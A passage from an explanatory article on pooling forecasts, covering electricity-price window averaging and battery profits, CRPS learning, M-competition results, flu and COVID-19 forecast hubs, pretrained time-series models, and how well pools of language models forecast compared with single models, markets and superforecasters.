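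Weron and Maciejowska (2026) tested in *From electricity prices to profits* whether window averaging also helps a battery owner. They forecast German and Spanish prices for 2022 to 2024 with three methods, using each method with one window and with an average over four windows. The first method, historical simulation, adds the forecast errors of the last 182 days to the new forecast. The second is the two-coefficient version of quantile regression. The third, repeated splitting, fits the model on randomly chosen days, collects its errors on other days and repeats this many times.

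The battery stored power bought in one hour and sold in a later one. Each cycle cost €40, and the battery stayed idle if the forecast risk of a loss was too high. The table shows profits as a share of the profit possible with perfect foresight.

| Market and method | CRPS, one window | CRPS, four windows | Profit, one window | Profit, four windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, historical simulation | 17.80 | 16.74 | 80.1% | 81.4% |
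| Germany, quantile regression | 17.22 | 16.23 | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Germany, repeated splitting | 18.31 | 16.42 | 84.3% | 85.5% |
| Spain, historical simulation | 12.93 | 12.18 | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| Spain, quantile regression | 12.84 | 12.05 | 63.5% | 61.6% |
| Spain, repeated splitting | 12.71 | 12.02 | 63.4% | 67.0% |

Averaging lowered the CRPS in every row, by 5.4% to 10.3%. The largest reduction, for repeated splitting in Germany, may be partly due to extra data, because two of the four windows used over 300 days for estimation and the single window used 182. Averaging still lowered the CRPS by about 6% for the other two methods, which never used more than 182 days.

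Averaging raised profits in Germany but lowered them in Spain for two of the three methods. With no cost per cycle, it slightly lowered Spanish profits for all three. At the €40 cost, repeated splitting with averaging beat a strategy based on point forecasts by 2.5 percentage points of the perfect-foresight profit in Germany and 5.5 in Spain. However, Weron and Maciejowska report each probabilistic strategy's profit at the risk limit that turned out most profitable, which a trader could not have known in advance.

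Good distributions for each hour are also not enough to forecast a battery's profit, which depends on the difference between two prices. The quantile regression treated the hours as independent, although their errors tend to move together and partly cancel when one price is subtracted from the other. So its 95% intervals for profit were too wide, and contained the actual profit about 97% to 98% of the time.

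### Different weights for different quantiles

One member may predict the middle of a distribution well and another its tails. Jonathan Berrisch and Florian Ziel developed a method called CRPS learning that gives each member a separate weight at every quantile. It updates the weights as outcomes arrive and smooths them across neighbouring quantiles to reduce noise. The method relies on the CRPS being an average of losses at individual quantiles. At the 90th percentile, each euro by which the forecast is too low adds nine times as much to the loss as each euro by which it is too high.

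*Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (Nitka and Weron, 2023) compared CRPS learning with equally weighted quantile averaging on 554 days of German prices from June 2019 to December 2020. Each pool contained four neural networks that forecast whole distributions, and some also included two forecasts from simpler models. CRPS learning was slightly more accurate on average. The best pool, which was significantly better than every other, used CRPS learning and included two linear-regression forecasts that were the least accurate of all twelve individual forecasts. Weak forecasts can therefore be worth including if they differ from the rest of the pool.

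Better forecast scores didn't lead to higher trading profits. Nitka and Weron simulated a battery owner who used the median forecasts to choose when to trade and the outer quantiles to set price limits. Equal weights mostly earned more than CRPS learning, particularly when the price limits were closest to the median. The pools' profits ranged from €6,544 to €12,225, depending on the members, the weights and the price limits. Perfect foresight would have earned €13,587, and trading at the same two hours every day, chosen with hindsight, would have earned €8,048.

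The likely reason is that the most accurate pool was worse than its equally weighted counterpart at the lowest few percentiles. Those percentiles make up a small part of the CRPS, but they mattered when German prices collapsed early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

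## How have pools of different models done in competitions and in use?

When researchers report that a pool beat its members, they may mean the average member, the member someone would have picked in advance, or the member that turned out best. Beating the average member proves little, because an equal-weight pool's squared error is never higher than the average of its members' squared errors. A pool that beats the best member has done impressively, but nobody knows which member that is until afterwards. A forecaster deciding whether to pool needs to compare the pool with the single model she would otherwise have used.

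In the M-competitions, which Spyros Makridakis has organised since the early 1980s, entrants forecast large collections of series whose later values they can't see. *To combine or not to combine*, a 2005 reanalysis of the 3,003 series in the third competition, M3, found that the best single methods were as accurate as the best combinations if both were picked with hindsight. When the researchers picked both with a rule that used only past data, the chosen combinations were more accurate than the chosen single methods, and their accuracy varied less. Pooling helped mainly because a poor choice of combination lost less accuracy than a poor choice of single method.

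### Economic growth and inflation

*Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004), which gave the forecast combination puzzle its name, is one of the best records of how pooling compares with a model chosen in advance. The study used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. It made a separate forecast of output growth from each predictor, such as an interest rate or a share index. The benchmark was an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past values and which many economists would have used anyway.

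Forecasts from single predictors were worse than the autoregression on average, and a predictor that worked in one country or decade often failed in the next. Combining these forecasts often beat the autoregression. The most successful combinations, including the simple mean, depended least on how well each forecast had recently performed. A pool can therefore beat a sensible benchmark even when its typical member can't. Here, the predictors' performance was too unstable for anyone to achieve this by choosing a single predictor.

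Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, compared the simple average of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters with more elaborate pools, including trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares weights and shrinkage. Few of these beat the simple average for GDP growth or unemployment. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but after allowing for the number of schemes they had tried, Genre and colleagues warned against assuming that the gains would last. Their warning is also relevant to the larger gains that Radchenko and colleagues later found in the same survey by limiting negative weights.

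### The M-competitions

The first M-competition had 1,001 series, and according to Wang and colleagues a simple average outperformed the individual methods. *Averages of Forecasts* then found that as more methods were averaged, accuracy improved and the choice of methods mattered less, which helps a forecaster who can't tell which methods are good.

M4, held in 2018, was much larger, with 100,000 series. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations. The table shows errors relative to those of a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast, so 0.90 means errors about 10% smaller.

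| Entry | Rank | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network | 1 | 0.821 |
| Nine methods, with weights learned across series | 2 | 0.838 |
| Median of four simple methods | 6 | 0.848 |
| Average of three exponential smoothing methods | Organisers' benchmark | 0.898 |

Pablo Montero-Manso and three colleagues took second place with a method that avoids the usual problem of estimating weights from one short track record. They held back the end of each series, forecast it with nine standard methods and recorded the errors. They also described each series by 42 features, such as the strength of its trend and seasonal pattern. They then trained a machine-learning model to turn those features into the nine weights that would have given the lowest errors across the whole collection. The wholesaler could get weights for her orders without any record of past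 forecasts, because the model would base them on what had worked for similar series.

The learned weights beat the organisers' benchmark by 6.7%. But the median of four methods beat it by 5.6% without learning any weights, so most of the improvement could come from choosing better methods to combine. Wang and colleagues add that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. The winner also combined forecasts, by averaging those of several trained networks.

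The M5 competition, held in 2020, used 42,840 series of Walmart sales. The winner took an equal-weight average of six forecasts for each series. All six came from models made of many decision trees, but the models were trained on different slices of the sales data and used two different methods to forecast several days ahead. The winner's error was about 22% lower than that of the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing that more than nine out of ten teams failed to beat. That margin doesn't measure the benefit of averaging, because the decision trees could also learn from prices, promotions and thousands of related products.

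In the M6 competition, teams forecast each month how 100 shares and funds would rank against each other. Most would have done better by giving every asset a 20% chance of finishing in each fifth of the ranking. As with window averaging on share returns, there was little for any method to predict.

### Influenza and COVID-19

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run influenza forecasting challenges since the 2013–14 season. For 2017–18, four research teams known as the FluSight Network pooled the predictive distributions of 21 models, using the weights that would have made the pool most accurate in past seasons. In real time, the pool did better on average than each of those models and came second in the challenge. It also beat the CDC's own pool, a simple average of all the submitted models.

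Trained weights rarely beat both equal weights and the model that turns out to be best, but they did here. The researchers had several past seasons of forecasts from every model, and flu returns each winter in a broadly similar form, so a model's past accuracy was some guide to its future accuracy.

COVID-19 had no past seasons on which to compare models. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and published an equal-weight pool. It first used the mean, then switched to the median in July 2020 because a few extreme forecasts could shift the mean a lot. In an evaluation of forecasts of deaths, the pool ranked in the top half of the field more than three quarters of the time, which no single model did. The pool often wasn't the best forecast in a given week, but a health department that picked one model in spring 2020 would have taken a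 much bigger risk.

Evan Ray and other researchers at the hub later compared the median with pools that gave more weight to teams with good recent records. The weighted pools could improve forecasts of deaths, where some teams were reliably better. For cases, the teams' relative performance kept changing, and the median was safer. The researchers recommended the median as the default.

Pools did badly at turning points. Many of the models projected the current trend, so most case forecasts were too low when a wave took off and too high after it peaked. When nearly every model errs in the same direction, the median does too, and changing the weights helps very little.

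### Pretrained time-series models

Until recently, forecasters fitted most models to the series they wanted to forecast, or to closely related ones. A pretrained time-series model has already learned from a large and varied collection of series, and can forecast a new one without being fitted to it. Several companies have released such models, and the models often share training data.

*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tested 33 ways of combining forecasts on about 90,000 series. The 11 models combined included statistical methods, neural networks, decision trees and one pretrained model, Chronos-Bolt. Combinations were typically more accurate than single models, even with a pretrained model in the pool.

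Pools made up only of pretrained models have gained less. Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, built collections of small models based on Chronos-Bolt. In one kind of collection, they trained every model on the same data, varying only the random starting point. In another, they began with a general model and trained copies of it on separate parts of the data, such as hourly or monthly series, for only 0.5% as many steps as the original training.

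The collections of specialists consistently did better than the collections of general models. Splitting the data by frequency gave errors about 4% to 5% lower than splitting it by subject, such as energy or retail. Collections of specialists with 4 million parameters each roughly matched single models with 200 to 500 million.

For each new dataset, Kayaalp and colleagues used either the specialist model that had done best on the latest observations or a weighted average of several specialists. The average was only slightly better than the single model a forecaster would have picked in advance, and they doubt that the difference justifies running several models. Most of the gain from specialists therefore seems to come from matching the model to the data, with a little more from averaging out their errors.

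### Language models as forecasters

Language models can estimate the probability of events such as elections and company listings, usually after searching for news. Researchers mostly judge these forecasts by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is an MSFE for probabilities, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

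Metaculus ran a tournament for 173 forecasting programs, or bots, in early 2026. On 99 of the questions, it also collected forecasts from ten professional forecasters and took their median. It chose the members of each bot team using only their results on the other questions. A score of zero would mean the bots and the professionals were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

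The highest-ranked bot scored −4.51 alone. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, although with 99 questions that difference may be luck. Performance fell as teams grew beyond ten, and the median of all 173 bots was clearly worse. Mannes and colleagues found the same pattern with people, where a few good judges did better than the whole group.

The main bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03. Metaculus chose and pooled the bots the same way both times, so the improvement probably came from better bots. Nine of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot when Metaculus scored everyone individually.

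*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), the newest test of well-known models, gave four models the same search results on prediction-market questions from September 2026. On the 144 questions with known outcomes, the models scored 0.217, 0.218, 0.220 and 0.244 (lower is better), an average of 0.225. The mean of their forecasts did no better than the best single model, so averaging improved on the models' average score by at most about 3.5%. The market price scored 0.176.

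A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.208 by itself on the same evidence, which is better than the pool of four. However, Tao and colleagues found that its lead over the three best older models could be due to chance. When models improve this quickly, replacing an old model may improve a pool more than adding another one.

Averaging repeated forecasts from one system also helps, because a language model gives different answers to the same question. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a single run scored 0.1182 on one set of questions and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, where lower is better. Most of the benefit came from the first five runs. Extremizing the mean with a fixed formula lowered the score to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had produced.

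The same researchers asked a language model to read the ten forecasts and choose the best. Its choices scored 0.1191, hardly better than the 0.1199 from taking one at random. It did better, scoring 0.1125, when it could search for evidence to settle the disagreements and then revise the average. That improvement came partly from new information, so this result isn't a pure test of pooling.

### Can two weaker models beat the best one?

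In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) put pools to a harder test, using forecasts by 70 language models from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting questions. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, with the models in each group having answered the same questions. In each group they found the best model in hindsight, then tried every pair of the other models, for a total of 1,121 pairs across the groups.

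| Pooling method | As good as the best model | Within 5% of it | As good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 6% | 31% | 66% |
| Learned weights | 28% | 65% | 96% |

A simple mean of two models was usually at least as good as either of them, but it rarely matched the best model in the group. Learned weights did much better. Peng and colleagues did not require these weights to sum to one, so the weights could also correct forecasts that were too high on average. Larger pools did little better than pairs. At least one pair matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, at least one trio did so in 12, and pools of four or five did so in 11.

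These figures make the learned weights look better than they would in real use. Peng and colleagues divided the questions at random, so the weights came from questions asked over the same period as the test questions, and sometimes from other parts of the same question. In real use, the weights would come from older questions and often from older models. The "11 of 16 groups" figure also depends on picking the right pair after the outcomes were known, and the largest group had 136 pairs to choose from.

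In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) trained weights on older questions. He asked 15 language models, without search, about 94 events that happened after their training data ended. The mean of their forecasts scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, both far worse than forecasting 50% every time. A logistic regression on the 15 forecasts scored 0.241, better than any single model.

With its learned weights, the regression scored 0.241, only slightly better than 0.25. It also beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so it must have gained most where the mean was badly wrong. Douven found that a formula using only the difference between two models' forecasts did almost as well, scoring 0.243, though it can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from toning down overconfident forecasts, which a simple average can't do when most of its members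 are overconfident in the same direction.

### Are the models too alike?

Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be too similar for averaging to help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people and concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise. By the formula for equally accurate members, averaging three models this correlated lowers the error variance by about 15%, and averaging more of them can lower it by at most 23%.

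The models' errors are correlated, but the correlation overstates how alike the models are. On a yes-or-no question, every forecaster's error includes the same unpredictable part of the outcome. Suppose two people who share no information forecast a series of coin tosses, and their forecasts vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because nearly all of each error comes from the coin. Averaging can't remove that part, so a high correlation means a small gain from averaging, but it doesn't prove that the forecasters have the same biases. Spiro's models were also older and worked without search.

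Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* by testing which models are worth adding to a pool. They pooled five models on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and scored the forecasts on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, because their forecasts were so similar. Adding a model they had trained specially for forecasting gained about 2.7 points.

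They then tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best mix used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 made the mix 1.7 points worse, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made it less than 0.1 points worse, because each could replace the other.

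The researchers picked the best mix using the same 113 outcomes. They give no margins of error, so the exact numbers are uncertain. They also work for Mantic, which sells forecasts and trained one of the models. But the general result agrees with Kayaalp and colleagues' work on time series. Models with the same training add little to each other, and changing what a model learns from makes it more useful to the pool.

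The models' search results also matter. In Tao and colleagues' test, switching the search service changed one model's score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four models differed by 0.027. When the models did much worse than the market, the main cause was public information missing from their search results. Four models given the same incomplete results can't supply the missing information, however they are weighted. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which models revised their forecasts more usefully when each had received different evidence. Tao and colleagues raise the possibility that a pool using several search services would gain more than one using several models.

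### Mixing language models with people and markets

People and markets might supply what the models lack. *AIA Forecaster* reports two tests of this, both with weights chosen to minimise the Brier score and then checked on questions not used to set them.

| Questions | AI alone | Market price | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |

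On the heavily traded markets, the AI system was less accurate than the market price, but a combination that gave the AI system a third of the weight was more accurate than either. On the ForecastBench questions, adding the price to the better AI forecast made it slightly worse.

But in Tao and colleagues' test, even a blend that relied mostly on the market was less accurate than the market alone. The gap in accuracy helps to explain the difference. A weaker forecast should get a positive weight only if the correlation between its errors and the better forecast's errors is below the ratio of the better forecast's root mean squared error to its own. That limit was about 0.94 for the AI system and the heavily traded markets. For Tao and colleagues' pool of four models, it was about 0.90 at most, which is harder to meet when both forecasts' errors include the same unpredictable part of the outcome.

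The tests also differed in how the models got their information. Tao and colleagues saved search results while the questions were still open. Most of *AIA Forecaster*'s results come from questions that were already settled, with filters to keep out later news. Such filters can fail badly. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the events with a date filter, one service's results effectively revealed the answer to 92% of the questions. In *AIA Forecaster*'s own checks, leaks barely changed its scores on ForecastBench, but any remaining leaks would make the AI system look more useful in a mix than it is.

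In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) is also sceptical about how much AI systems add to a market price. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price on its market questions, so they could copy it. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. According to Dominus, 442 of them did worse than the price, and none beat it by more than chance could explain, given how many were tested.

Results against human crowds are more favourable to AI. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the median of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, pools several models and uses another model to review their reasoning. The institute last collected the superforecasters'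 predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

Cassi's result compares one pool with another, so it avoids an objection that a reader raised to the institute's earlier post on ForecastBench. The reader thought it unfair to compare one model with the median of a human crowd, since a median usually beats its typical member. Cassi's result doesn't show whether a mix of the two pools would be better than either alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models on ForecastBench are positively correlated, which limits what a mix can gain.

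### When one model beat the pool

A single model has sometimes beaten every pool. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), 20 language models and a group of human experts ranked new business ventures before anyone knew how the ventures would do. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking was closer to the actual results than any combined ranking, including those from the top three models, all 20 models, the humans alone, and the models and humans together. Combining Gemini with the best human expert also made the ranking worse. The forecasters differed widely in accuracy, so combining Gemini's ranking with others pulled it towards weaker ones.

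That comparison is with the best of the 20 models, which the researchers could identify only after the results came in. Someone who had to choose one model beforehand might well have done worse than the pool.

A forecaster can see and act on a model's lead if it lasts. *An empirical comparison of alternative schemes for combining electricity spot price forecasts* (Nowotarski, Raviv and colleagues, 2014) tested seven averaging schemes in three European and US markets. Equal weights did well only where no single model was consistently ahead of the others.

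The other losses in this section and the previous ones have a similar cause. The median of all 173 Metaculus bots lost to a single good bot because it counted every weak bot's forecast. In Koop and Korobilis's inflation forecasts, fast discounting similarly gave weight to thousands of mediocre models. Tao and colleagues' models added nothing to the market price because the market was much more accurate and already reflected most of the information in the models' forecasts.

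When one model has a lasting lead, forecasters can give it more weight instead of giving up on pooling. In Nowotarski and colleagues' tests, regression with restricted weights could do this, and on average it still beat the individual models. Unrestricted regression and Bayesian model averaging also use past performance, but they were unsuitable for the prices in these tests.
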